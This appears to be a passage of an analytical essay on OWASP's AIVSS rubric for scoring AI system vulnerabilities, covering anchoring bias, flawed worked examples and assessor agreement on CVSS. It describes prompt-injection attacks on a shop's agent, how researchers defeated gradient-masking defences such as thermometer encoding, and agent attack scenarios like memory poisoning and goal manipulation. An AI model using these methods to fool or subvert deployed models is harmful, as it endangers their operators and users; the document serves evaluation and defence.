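Even a well-chosen example can distort a score if it describes something that happened only once. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987), Kevin Murphy and Joseph Constans had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate the lecturer. The scales included examples of good or bad moments that occurred on the tape but were untypical of the lecture. Ratings moved towards those examples. Half the participants read the scale before watching and half only afterwards, and the bias was much the same in both groups. Murphy and Constans concluded that the examples probably affect what people recall when they rate rather than what they notice while they watch.

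The furniture shop's engineer could easily make this mistake. Two attacks out of 40 produced undeserved refunds, and those two are the ones the engineer will remember and describe to colleagues. The worst example on the prompt-injection item, "Model is easily manipulated by prompt injection attacks", describes those two attacks much better than it describes all 40. An engineer who scores from memory may therefore give too high a score, and reading the rubric before the test would probably not prevent this.

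### Experiments on the anchoring effect

Bare numbers can shift people's judgments, as the description did in the lecture experiment. In "Judgment under Uncertainty", published in *Science* in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported spinning a wheel marked from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. The participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

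Anchors affect professionals too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and gave them thick packets of information that listed different asking prices. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The $18,000 difference in asking price shifted the average valuation by $7,379, or 41% of that difference. For business students, the shift was 48%. The number of agents was small, but they valued houses for a living and had inspected this one.

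The largest replication is the first Many Labs project, in which Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a set of classic experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Four of the questions tested anchoring. In one, they told some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then asked for its height. Anchoring appeared on all four questions and was larger than in the original experiment.

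Those hints were true, though, so a sensible person might use them. An asking price is also some evidence of what a house is worth. Evidence from plainly meaningless numbers is more mixed. The encyclopedia entry *Anchoring effect* reports that a few studies used clearly random procedures, such as rolling a die, and found no effect. But *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* cites an experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues in which a throw of two dice set the prosecutor's demand, which still influenced legal professionals' sentences.

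This dispute matters less for AIVSS than it might seem, because no assessor thinks OWASP chose 0.8 at random. The number is part of the official instructions, and most people would take it seriously, so the asking price is a closer comparison than the wheel. If assessors reacted as strongly as the estate agents, those who had seen only an example at 0.8 would score a system about 0.25 higher than those who had seen only one at 0.2 (41% of the 0.6 difference), which is enough to change the band. But the real rubric gives four values spanning the scale, and their effects may partly cancel out. The classic experiments give each person a single number, so they don't measure how much.

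Asking the assessor for a range instead of one number would not necessarily prevent anchoring. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024), 732 people reported how likely they thought each of several possible answers was. An anchor changed the average, spread and skew of these beliefs. If an assessor writes "0.5 to 0.8", the printed example may have influenced both numbers.

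### Three explanations of the pull

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and their explanations have different consequences for someone like Ana. Suppose she would accept any score from 0.3 to 0.6 for the furniture shop's agent, but reads "0.8: Model is easily manipulated by prompt injection attacks" before scoring it.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. Ana starts at 0.8, sees that it is too high and moves down until the score seems acceptable, at 0.6. Had she started at 0.2, she would have moved up and stopped at 0.3. The error is larger when her range of acceptable scores is wider, and vague bands widen it. According to the research notes in *Anchoring Bias*, people adjust too little even when they are experts or know about the effect. Later experiments by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggest that this explanation fits best when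 people supply the starting number themselves. For instance, many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start from 1776 and work forwards.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed an explanation called selective accessibility in 1997. On this account, Ana first considers whether the agent is a 0.8 by looking for facts that would make it one, and she thinks of the two undeserved refunds. She rejects 0.8, but when she then chooses her own score, she recalls the refunds more easily than the 38 failed attacks. In one of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, people compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a high or low number and then estimated either its height or its width. The number influenced the width estimates much less, as one would expect if the comparison had brought to mind facts about height.

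Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor often changes how people use the scale without changing what they believe. People who have just estimated the weight of a small animal give a giraffe fewer pounds than other people do. They think the giraffe is just as heavy, but 1,000 pounds now seems like more to them. Under this account, called scale distortion, 0.4 seems small to Ana after a score of 0.8. She still thinks the agent is moderately hard to manipulate, but she now needs 0.5 or 0.6 to express that.

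One could test these explanations by asking Ana for a second judgement in different units, such as how many of the next 40 attacks she expects to succeed.

| Explanation | Why Ana's score is too high | Her forecast for the next 40 attacks | What should reduce the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | She starts at 0.8 and stops too soon | Little or no change | Effort to keep adjusting after the first acceptable score |
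| Selective accessibility | She remembers mainly the successful attacks | Too high as well | Recalling the 38 failures before scoring |
| Scale distortion | Other scores sound small after 0.8 | No change | Answering on a different scale |

If selective accessibility is right, the example has given Ana a worse opinion of the agent, which she may carry into her written report and her advice on what to fix. If scale distortion is right, the example has changed only her number, not her opinion. Her notes would then not mislead a reader, but comparing her 0.6 with somebody else's 0.4 still would. The two explanations can both be true, and experiments support each under some conditions.

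### How the spread of cases moves a middling score

Assessors also judge a system against other systems they know. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, published in 1965, describes how. A person who rates something on a scale compromises between two tendencies. One is to place it according to how far it lies between the lowest and highest cases in mind. The other is to use all parts of the scale about equally often, so that a case with many others below it gets a high rating. Parducci wrote the rating as a weighted average:

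rating = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is the case's distance from the lowest case, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest cases. The frequency value is the share of the other cases that lie below the case being scored. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a value near one half fits many experiments.

Suppose attacks on a chatbot succeed 20% of the time, and two assessors each compare it with four other systems. Both use the same system that no attack has beaten and the same system that attackers beat 80% of the time. Each assessor's other two systems fall between those, and only these differ between the assessors.

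| Attack success rates the assessor has in mind | Range value | Frequency value | Rating with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 5%, 10%, **20%**, 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0%, **20%**, 50%, 65%, 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither assessor is mistaken about the chatbot, but they compare it with different systems. The first usually sees well-defended systems, finds the chatbot worse than most and gives it 0.50, in the middle of the medium band. The second usually sees weak ones and gives it 0.25, in the low band.

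Parducci found the same thing with moral judgements. Students rated acts such as pocketing a previous customer's tip for a waitress more harshly in a list of mild misdeeds than in a list of serious ones. Fixed examples are supposed to prevent this by letting an assessor compare a system with the printed cases instead of with the systems she scored last month. This should work when the system closely matches one of the cases. When it falls between two of them, she has to estimate the score, and the other systems she remembers can still affect her estimate.

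The lack of an example at 1.0 creates a related problem. OWASP places a model that attackers easily manipulate at 0.8, so something must be worse, but the rubric doesn't describe it. If one assessor takes the worst case to be a model that obeys half of all injections, and another takes it to be a model that obeys every one, then a model that obeys a quarter of them has a range value of 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

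### The values that OWASP printed

The early AIVSS scale runs from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, but its 156 worked examples use only five of the eleven available scores: 0.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

The writers most likely wanted a typical case for each band and chose the midpoint. The midpoint of 0.1 to 0.3 is 0.2, and the midpoint of 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.5. The midpoint of 0.7 to 1.0 is 0.85, which a writer using one decimal place has to round to 0.8 or 0.9. This is a guess, but it would explain why the top band has two different example scores even if the cases are equally severe.

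Assessors need the most help with cases near the boundaries, since typical cases are easy to recognise. A pair of examples at 0.3 and 0.4, each with a sentence explaining why it falls above or below the boundary, would have helped Ana and Ben more than the examples at 0.2 and 0.5 did.

The rounding at the top can also affect scores directly. The "Continuous Monitoring" item has an example at 0.9 in which a company collects no logs and does no monitoring. The "Operations" item has one at 0.8 in which a company collects no logs and has no process for responding to incidents. An assessor who follows the examples would give a company with all of these failings 0.9 on the first item and 0.8 on the second, though nothing about the company explains the difference.

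The research on examples and anchoring suggests several predictions about how people would use this rubric. Nobody appears to have tested them.

- **Scores will pile up on the printed values.** If assessors used every value within a band equally often, a third of low scores would be 0.2, a third of medium scores would be 0.5 and a quarter of critical/high scores would be 0.8. The prediction is that these shares will be clearly larger.
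- **The most common top score will follow the example.** It will be 0.9 on the 11 items with an example at 0.9, and 0.8 on the other 28, although the band is the same.
- **Scores of 1.0 will be rare**, even for systems with no defences at all, because assessors will stop at the worst case they can see.
- **Reversing the order will lower scores.** OWASP lists the examples from best to worst, so 0.8 or 0.9 is the last number an assessor reads. Anchoring on the most recent number would push scores up.
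- **Moving a distant example will move middling scores**, as in the case of the worst example at 1.0. The effect may be slight. At the estate agents' rate of 41%, a move from 0.8 to 1.0 would add only 0.08, so a trial would need many assessors to detect it.

A cluster of scores at the example values would not prove that assessors were biased, because many systems may really resemble the examples and people like round numbers such as 0.5. A fair test would give half the assessors only the bands and the other half the bands with examples. Both groups would score systems that experts had already placed between the examples. If the second group gave more scores of exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 than the first, the printed numbers would be the likely cause. The second group might also agree more closely, simply because more of its members settle on 0.5.

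The one completed assessment in the early rubric does not support the first prediction. OWASP's sample has 15 item scores, four of which match an example score printed for the same item. Eleven of the 15 are in the critical/high band and four in the medium band, so picking at random within the right band would produce about 11 × ¼ + 4 × ⅓, or 4.1 matches. The most common score, used six times, is 0.7, which no example has. The notes beside several of the 0.7s repeat the band's wording, such as "No data integrity checks", so the writer may have matched the band's description and then taken its lowest value. But the project wrote this assessment itself to illustrate the rubric on an imaginary system, and a team new to the rubric may rely on the examples much more.

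### Anchoring in security and threat assessment

No published experiment appears to have tested anchoring in vulnerability scores or other estimates of cyber risk. Two studies come close. In *Measuring Attitude*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) offered information security professionals choices between risky lotteries and found that describing the same decision as a gain or a loss changed their answers. This is framing rather than anchoring, but it shows that the way a problem is presented can affect security professionals too. The experiment in *Mental Firewall Breached* included an anchor in the instructions for a simulated cyberattack, but it concerned the attacks that participants chose, so it has little bearing on how defenders score weaknesses.

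The nearest evidence comes from the military. Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, studied officers whose rules required them to start from the most recent assessment of a threat. The Swedish Defence University (2017) described what seems to be the same experiment. One group assessed a threat from scratch, while two others also received some of the earlier assessments. The group that worked from scratch moved furthest from the earlier conclusions. The other two stayed close to them, were reluctant to lower the threat level and mostly recommended raising it.

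Staying close to an earlier assessment can be reasonable, since the people who wrote it may have known something the new assessor doesn't. The reluctance to lower a score is harder to defend, and it matters for AIVSS because OWASP tells organisations in the early rubric to reassess a system after fixing its weaknesses and update the score. The assessor will usually have the old score on the same form. If she behaves like the officers, she might give 0.5 to a chatbot that once scored 0.8 and now resists nearly every attack, when someone who hadn't seen the old score would give it 0.2. An organisation could easily check for this by having a second assessor score the repaired system without seeing the old score.

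## Whether the published examples are correct

Assessors can agree on a wrong score, as they did with the bank's chatbot, and an incorrect worked example makes this more likely. Early AIVSS contains a clearly incorrect example. The ten examples in version 0.8 have other faults. Several contradict the definitions they illustrate, and all of them end in a high or critical score.

### Hidden gradients at 0.2

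Early AIVSS rates a model under "Gradient Masking/Obfuscation" by how well it hides its gradients. An image classifier calculates a label, such as "cat", from the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the model's error would rise (or fall, if the number is negative) as that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker with the gradient slightly brightens the pixels with positive numbers, slightly darkens those with negative numbers, recalculates the gradient for the altered photograph and repeats. After enough steps, the model often labels the cat as something else, although a person sees no difference. Without the gradient, the attacker has to find the right combination of changes to thousands of pixels in some other way, so hiding it looked like a promising defence.

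OWASP gives 0.2 to a model that uses "advanced techniques like shattered gradients", and also lists thermometer encoding as a strong technique in its low band. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "shattered gradients" to name a failure in which gradients do not exist or are wrong, and gives thermometer encoding as one example of a defence that causes it.

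Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. A tiny change therefore usually has no effect, and an attacker can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the pixel. But the model's answer can still change when a pixel crosses from one level to the next, so the weakness remains even though attackers can't find it with the usual method.

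Athalye and colleagues got around this by running each photograph through the real encoding but replacing the steps with smooth ramps when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but pointed in roughly the right direction, which was enough over many repetitions. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and changed each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The developers of thermometer encoding had reported that their model still labelled 50% of attacked photographs correctly. Under the new attack it labelled none correctly, no better than a model without any defence. A version that also had adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for a model with adversarial training alone.

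The original results already indicated that the direct attack was not working properly. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, but the direct attack cut the accuracy of the combined defence only to 80%, while photographs altered to fool a different model cut it to 67%.

The researchers examined nine defences, including thermometer encoding, all from papers accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradients that a defence hides by design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not improve on the attacks in the original papers. The study was more than seven years old when OWASP opened its repository.

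Researchers still hold this view. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names three types of defence that have held up well: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which adds random noise to the input and takes the most likely answer) and formal verification. Gradient masking is not among them. According to *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), specialists generally discourage it as a main defence and regard it as "an artifact to be avoided".

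Gradients of zero can also be an accidental artifact. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some classifiers trained on voting data had gradients of zero only because of how computers store decimals. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models compressed by rounding their internal numbers. An attacker can instead prepare an attack on an uncompressed substitute, and such attacks often have a higher success rate against compressed models than against ordinary ones. An assessor who tried to calculate these models' gradients and got zeros might well score the models as strongly defended.

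The rubric can rank two models in the wrong order. The model with thermometer encoding alone got every attacked photograph wrong. It matches the 0.8 example for evasion resistance, a model easily fooled by small changes to an image, but gets 0.2 for gradient masking. The model with adversarial training alone matches the 0.5 example for evasion resistance, one fooled only by more sophisticated attacks. It does not hide its gradients, so it gets 0.9 for gradient masking. OWASP's sample assessment averages these two items to score robustness, which gives 0.5 to the model that failed completely and a worse score, 0.7, to the one that still labelled 47% of the photographs correctly.

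The example at 0.0, a model that uses encryption to make its gradients completely inaccessible, could still be easy to fool, because attackers don't need gradients. According to NIST, recent methods that only send inputs and observe the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP could reply that this item covers only whether gradients are hidden and that evasion resistance has its own item, but it placed this item under "Model Robustness", which it defines as resilience to adversarial attacks and degradation. Hiding gradients may still have some value for privacy, since the 0.5 example mentions that they can reveal information about the model.

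OWASP dropped the item along with the bands in version 0.5, but developers still make the underlying mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found it in defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data. Developers had altered the gradients that attackers use, then tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the change.

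The 0.2 example for prompt injection also looks optimistic, because the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. This is weaker evidence of an error than the gradient case, because layered defences do make attacks harder and OWASP never specified how hard an attack must be for a score of 0.2.

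### Examples that contradict their definitions

Version 0.8 has ten full worked examples, one for each of the risks to AI agents that OWASP considers most important. Each example describes an attack, gives its CVSS score, scores the ten amplification factors with a short reason for each, and calculates the final score. The arithmetic is correct in all ten, but many of the factor scores do not fit OWASP's definitions.

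The published examples depart from the scoring rule most clearly on self-modification. Changing only prompts or settings should score 0.5, while writing or running code, or changing tools or control flow (the logic that decides which step comes next), should score 1.0. Six of the ten examples do not follow this rule.

| Example | OWASP's score | OWASP's reason | Score under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
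| Tool misuse | 0.5 | It updates configurations but runs no self-modifying code | 1.0: it has tools that generate and execute code |
| Cascading failures | 0.5 | Agents may change their retry logic | 1.0: retry logic is part of control flow |
| Memory manipulation | 1.0 | It modifies its context through retrieval | 0.0: it only reads from a database |
| Critical systems | 1.0 | It overrides its safety configuration | 0.5: it changes only its settings |
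| Untraceability | 0.5 | Behaviour varies between copies of the agent | 0.0: no copy changes itself |
| Goal manipulation | 1.0 | It updates its own goal state | 0.5 at most: its tools and code stay the same |

None of the three examples that score 1.0 meets the definition of 1.0, but two examples that score 0.5 do. In the memory example, a disgruntled employee plants false information in a database that a company's public-relations agent consults. As OWASP describes it, the agent only reads the database and modifies nothing.

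The goal-manipulation example is more arguable. OWASP introduces the factor with the question "Can it change goals/tools/code?", which supports counting a new goal. But goals do not appear in any of the three score descriptions, and the closest match is 0.5, for an agent that can rewrite its own prompts. Choosing 0.5 would lower the final score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from high to medium.

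Other factors have similar problems, often because OWASP describes the attack rather than the agent. Persistence is supposed to measure how long an agent keeps its memory. But the untraceability example gets 0.5 because gaps in the logs last until someone fixes the defect, and the supply-chain example gets 0.5 because a backdoor stays in place. Neither reason concerns the agent's memory. Non-determinism is supposed to measure how much the agent's own behaviour varies when its input is the same. But in the impersonation example, where an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, the agent scores 1.0 because the outcome depends on how the victim responds. The examples for access control and orchestration fit the definitions much better.

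On a more generous reading, the examples show how to interpret the definitions, as court decisions do for a law. OWASP calls the amplification factors' part of the score "Vulnerability-Specific", and many of its reasons refer to "this scenario". Its designers may have wanted assessors to score each factor by its role in a particular attack. This would explain the tool-misuse example, in which the agent uses its code tools to infect other systems rather than to rewrite itself.

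But the examples do not interpret self-modification consistently. Changing a configuration scores 0.5 in the tool-misuse and orchestration examples but 1.0 in the critical-systems example, where an agent shuts down a city's water supply. If the score is higher because overriding a safety setting at a water plant is more dangerous than most configuration changes, the factor is measuring danger, which the CVSS score already covers. OWASP describes its table of definitions as the criteria "required to assign a score" and says the examples only "illustrate" the method. An assessor who finds a conflict should therefore follow the definitions, though it would help if OWASP said so directly.

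Without it, Ana and Ben have something new to disagree about. Suppose the furniture shop's agent keeps notes on each customer and reads them at the next visit, but cannot change its prompts, settings, tools or code. Ana follows the definition and scores the agent 0.0 for self-modification. Ben notices that the notes change the agent's context, just as the database does in the memory example, and scores it 1.0. With only the definition, both would probably have chosen 0.0.

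Some of the CVSS scores in the examples are doubtful too. For goal manipulation, OWASP marks the attack as needing a user's active participation because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. But CVSS counts only users other than the attacker, as OWASP explained in the early rubric. Correcting this would raise the CVSS score of 2.1, so the final score might stay high even with a lower score for self-modification. OWASP uses the rise from 2.1 to 7.1 to argue that the agent's powers are the main source of risk here, and advises owners to restrict such an agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. The correction would weaken that argument, because part of the rise comes from a starting score that is too low.

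The cascading-failures example contradicts itself. OWASP says that the first agent "is not compromised; it just passes the message" to other agents, which then crash. Yet the CVSS answers assign a high loss of availability to the first agent as well.

### No low or medium results

The final scores of the ten examples are all in the top third of the scale.

| Example | CVSS score | Final score | Severity level |
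|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 9.4 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | High |
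| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | High |

The CVSS scores cover all four severity levels, but seven of the ten final scores are critical and the other three are high. A team that uses version 0.8 and gets a final score of 5.2 therefore has no published case at the same severity level to compare it with. The early rubric was better in this respect because every item had an example in every band.

The order of the scores is more encouraging. OWASP's experts ranked the ten risks by severity, and the final scores follow a broadly similar order. Tool misuse is first in the experts' ranking and second by score, and goal manipulation is last in both. The main exception is supply-chain risk, which is eighth in the ranking but tied for third by score. This agreement is only weak support for the scores, because the same project chose the scenarios, and a milder scenario for any of these risks would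 have scored lower.

OWASP would probably reply that it deliberately chose severe examples. They illustrate the core risks to AI agents, and all of them use the default assumption that the system has no effective defences. A serious attack on a powerful, unprotected agent should get a high score, and mostly low scores for ten core risks would be much stranger. This reply explains the high scores well, and the scores alone give no reason to think they are wrong.

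The examples are still not a sufficient guide. They are the only full demonstrations of the method, and most organisations will also need to score modest agents that have at least some defences. Deciding whether defences are weak, partial or strong is one of the harder judgements in version 0.8, as Ana and Ben found, and no example shows how to make it. OWASP could have fixed this while keeping to its core risks by scoring the same ten attacks a second time against systems with strong defences. All ten results would then have been medium, from 4.7 to 6.7.

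The factor scores are just as lopsided. Of the 100 in the ten examples, 66 are 1.0, 21 are 0.5 and 13 are 0.0. Opacity is 1.0 in every example, so an assessor whose agent keeps partial records of its decisions has a one-line definition and no similar case to compare. No example has 0.0 for autonomy or non-determinism, or 0.5 for context. Range-frequency theory predicts that assessors judge an agent partly against the other agents they have in mind. If so, an agent that would look powerful beside a simple chatbot may look ordinary beside example agents that run water plants and infect company networks, and an assessor might give it 0.5 for a factor where it deserves 1.0. Anchoring on the many 1.0s would instead raise the score. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger.

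Adding one ordinary example would help with several of these gaps. For example, a museum's agent might answer questions about opening hours from a fixed list, keep full records and have no tools or memory. If its ten factors total 1.5 and its CVSS score is 2.1, the same as in the goal-manipulation example, OWASP's formula gives it 3.2, which is low.

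## How far human assessors agree

Several research teams have had assessors score the same security weaknesses separately and then compared the scores. Most of this research concerns CVSS. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a disagreement, so this section starts with the statistics.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each score ten chatbots on early AIVSS's prompt-injection item, without seeing each other's scores.

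| Chatbot | Ana | Ben | Within 0.1? | Same band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which the assessors agree. They chose exactly the same number for four of the ten chatbots (40%). Agreement rises to 80% if scores 0.1 apart also count, and is 70% if the assessors only have to choose the same band.

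The last two rules lead to opposite results for half the chatbots. Scores of 0.3 and 0.4 are close enough to agree under the rule based on distance, but they fall in different bands. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 are too far apart under that rule, but they fall in the same band. The better rule depends on how the owner uses the scores. If a company fixes every chatbot in the medium band or above, it will fix chatbot 3 if the score is 0.4 but not if it is 0.3.

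Percentages also ignore luck. Two assessors who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often Ana and Ben would match if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. Ana put four chatbots in the low band, four in medium and two in critical/high. Ben put two in low, five in medium and three in critical/high. Expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.34, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

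Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between low and medium as heavily as one between low and critical/high. Weighted kappa counts disagreements more heavily the further apart the bands are. With linear weights, a two-band disagreement counts twice as much as a one-band disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Ana and Ben never differ by more than one band, so their kappa rises to 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

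Krippendorff's alpha also compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce, but it pools everyone's scores to work out the chance level. It works with any number of assessors and with missing scores. The researcher has to choose what counts as a large difference. Alpha for Ana and Ben is 0.56 if only the band names matter, and 0.87 if the numbers are treated as an interval scale. The higher figure assumes that every step of 0.1 is the same size, and nothing in early AIVSS supports that assumption.

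| What counts as agreement | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same number | Kappa | 0.31 |
| The same band | Kappa | 0.55 |
| The same band, with part credit for a neighbouring one | Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.74 |
| Numbers close together | Alpha, interval scale | 0.87 |

Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a widely used set of labels for kappa in 1977. By their labels, 0.31 is "fair" and 0.87 is "almost perfect", although both values come from the same ten pairs of scores.

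Kappa can also be low when percentage agreement is high. Suppose two assessors sort 100 systems into medium and high. Both call 90 of them medium, and each calls five systems high that the other calls medium. They agree on 90% of the systems, but never that a system is high. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

### What CVSS users chose

The most detailed study of CVSS is *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, by Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024). They recruited 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each person read short descriptions of four weaknesses from a set of eight and scored them with CVSS 3.1.

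The researchers first asked experienced users which CVSS questions cause arguments, then focused on three. "Attack vector" is where the attacker has to be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent network, on the machine itself ("local") or physically present. "User interaction" is whether anyone besides the attacker has to do something. "Scope" is whether a flaw in one component can harm others outside that component's security boundary.

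| Weakness | Question | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome mishandles an image inside a PDF | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Acrobat mishandles a malformed PDF | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Banking app fails to check a server's identity | Attack vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | 76% required | 0.25 |
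| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Five of the weaknesses | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares how widely the answers vary with how widely they would vary if people picked at random. It is 0 for random answers and 1 for complete agreement. The banking app has a much higher coefficient than Acrobat, although similar shares of participants chose the most popular answer. Wunder and colleagues explain that "adjacent" comes right after "network" in the list of answers, while "local" is two steps away. Choosing "adjacent" instead of "network" therefore counts as a small disagreement, just as a difference of 0.1 between Ana's and Ben's scores can.

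Scope had the lowest agreement. With a 60–40 split, two participants picked at random would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

The cross-site scripting cases show how such disagreements arise. In this kind of attack, a website runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim must click a crafted link, while in the stored form, the code is on the website and runs for anyone who opens the page. The official guidance counts opening the page as user interaction, but many participants did not. Assessors can disagree in this way even when they agree on how the attack works, and choosing words instead of numbers does not prevent it.

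Only some of these disagreements affect the final severity level. The official answers for Chrome and Acrobat differ only in the attack vector, and their scores, 8.8 and 7.8, are both high. But changing the scope of the Chrome flaw raises its score to 9.6, which is critical.

These results probably understate how consistent CVSS is overall, because the researchers deliberately picked questions that people argue about. The questions they left out are not necessarily easy, though. The researchers excluded questions about privileges and impact because the answers depend too much on system details that a short description leaves out.

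### Answers that were already in print

The Chrome and Acrobat cases came from the official CVSS examples, which give the correct answer to every question with an explanation. Participants could have looked up both cases, but about 30% still chose a different attack vector from the one given for Chrome, and about 40% did for Acrobat.

One likely reason is that few people read the examples. Around 30% of participants had never consulted the CVSS documentation, and about half had last done so months or years earlier. Only about a quarter used it while scoring, and 77% used an online calculator with short explanations of each question. Many were also unsure of the definitions. When the researchers asked what "availability" covers, only 74 of the 196 gave the official answer, the performance and operation of the affected component. Another 112 thought it covered data as well.

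Some of the disagreement also comes from the guidance. The official answer for Acrobat is "local", because the flaw is in a program that opens a file on the user's machine. But the examples recommend "network" when a victim could load the file either from a network or from local media. Another document has a rule about files that one program receives and passes to another. An assessor who had read only part of this guidance could reasonably choose "network".

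The study shows that publishing a correct example is not enough to make assessors follow it, even when they are scoring an identical case. It does not show that worked examples fail when people read them. Early AIVSS has an advantage because it prints its examples directly below the criteria, but assessors still have to match their own systems to the examples.

### Working backwards from the total

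Two of the eight weaknesses cause no damage by themselves. In one, a web server reveals which software version it runs, which helps an attacker look up known flaws. In the other, a router's software leaves out a protection for login cookies. CVSS scores a weakness zero if it causes no damage, but only 9.2% of participants rated the first weakness that way and 7.1% the second. Participants gave the missing cookie protection the widest variety of severity levels of all eight weaknesses.

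Some participants disliked the scores their answers produced. One wrote that the server's details were not very sensitive, but that marking confidentiality as unaffected would reduce the score to zero, which seemed too low. Another, P73, changed the inputs until the score looked right, and described the calculation as "forced to have Low score by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector".

P73 may have had a sensible view of the weakness, but anyone who later reads the answers will think that an attacker needs physical access. A colleague could at least notice that this is false. The same behaviour would be almost impossible to detect in early AIVSS, where an assessor who thinks a final score is too high can change several items from 0.6 to 0.5. Both numbers lie in the medium band, so no fact about the system contradicts either.

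### Experience and reading the documentation

Wunder and colleagues also looked for differences between accurate and inaccurate assessors, counting an answer as correct if it matched the official guidance for similar cases. Neither years of using CVSS nor people's own rating of how well they knew the documentation made a difference. But participants who used the documentation during assessments scored about 0.4 standard deviations better than those who did not, and those who correctly answered more questions about its contents also did better.

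This is encouraging for anyone who writes a rubric, but the link between reading documentation and scoring well may only reflect how careful people are. The documentation also defines the correct answers, so people who follow it will match them almost by definition. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in scores. Attending an official training course had no measurable effect, though very few participants had taken one.

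Two earlier studies compared assessors with the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) instead of with each other. Hannes Holm and Khalid Khan Afridi published the larger one in 2015. According to Wunder and colleagues, 384 people each scored ten flaws with CVSS version 2, and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from the database's. This measures accuracy only if the database is right, and some of the differing ratings may have been better than the official ones.

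In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) had 73 security professionals, information security students and computer science students score 30 flaws with CVSS 3.0. The computer science students were the least accurate, but the other two groups' scores also varied widely. The researchers left out the Scope metric because even the experts who design CVSS disagreed about it.

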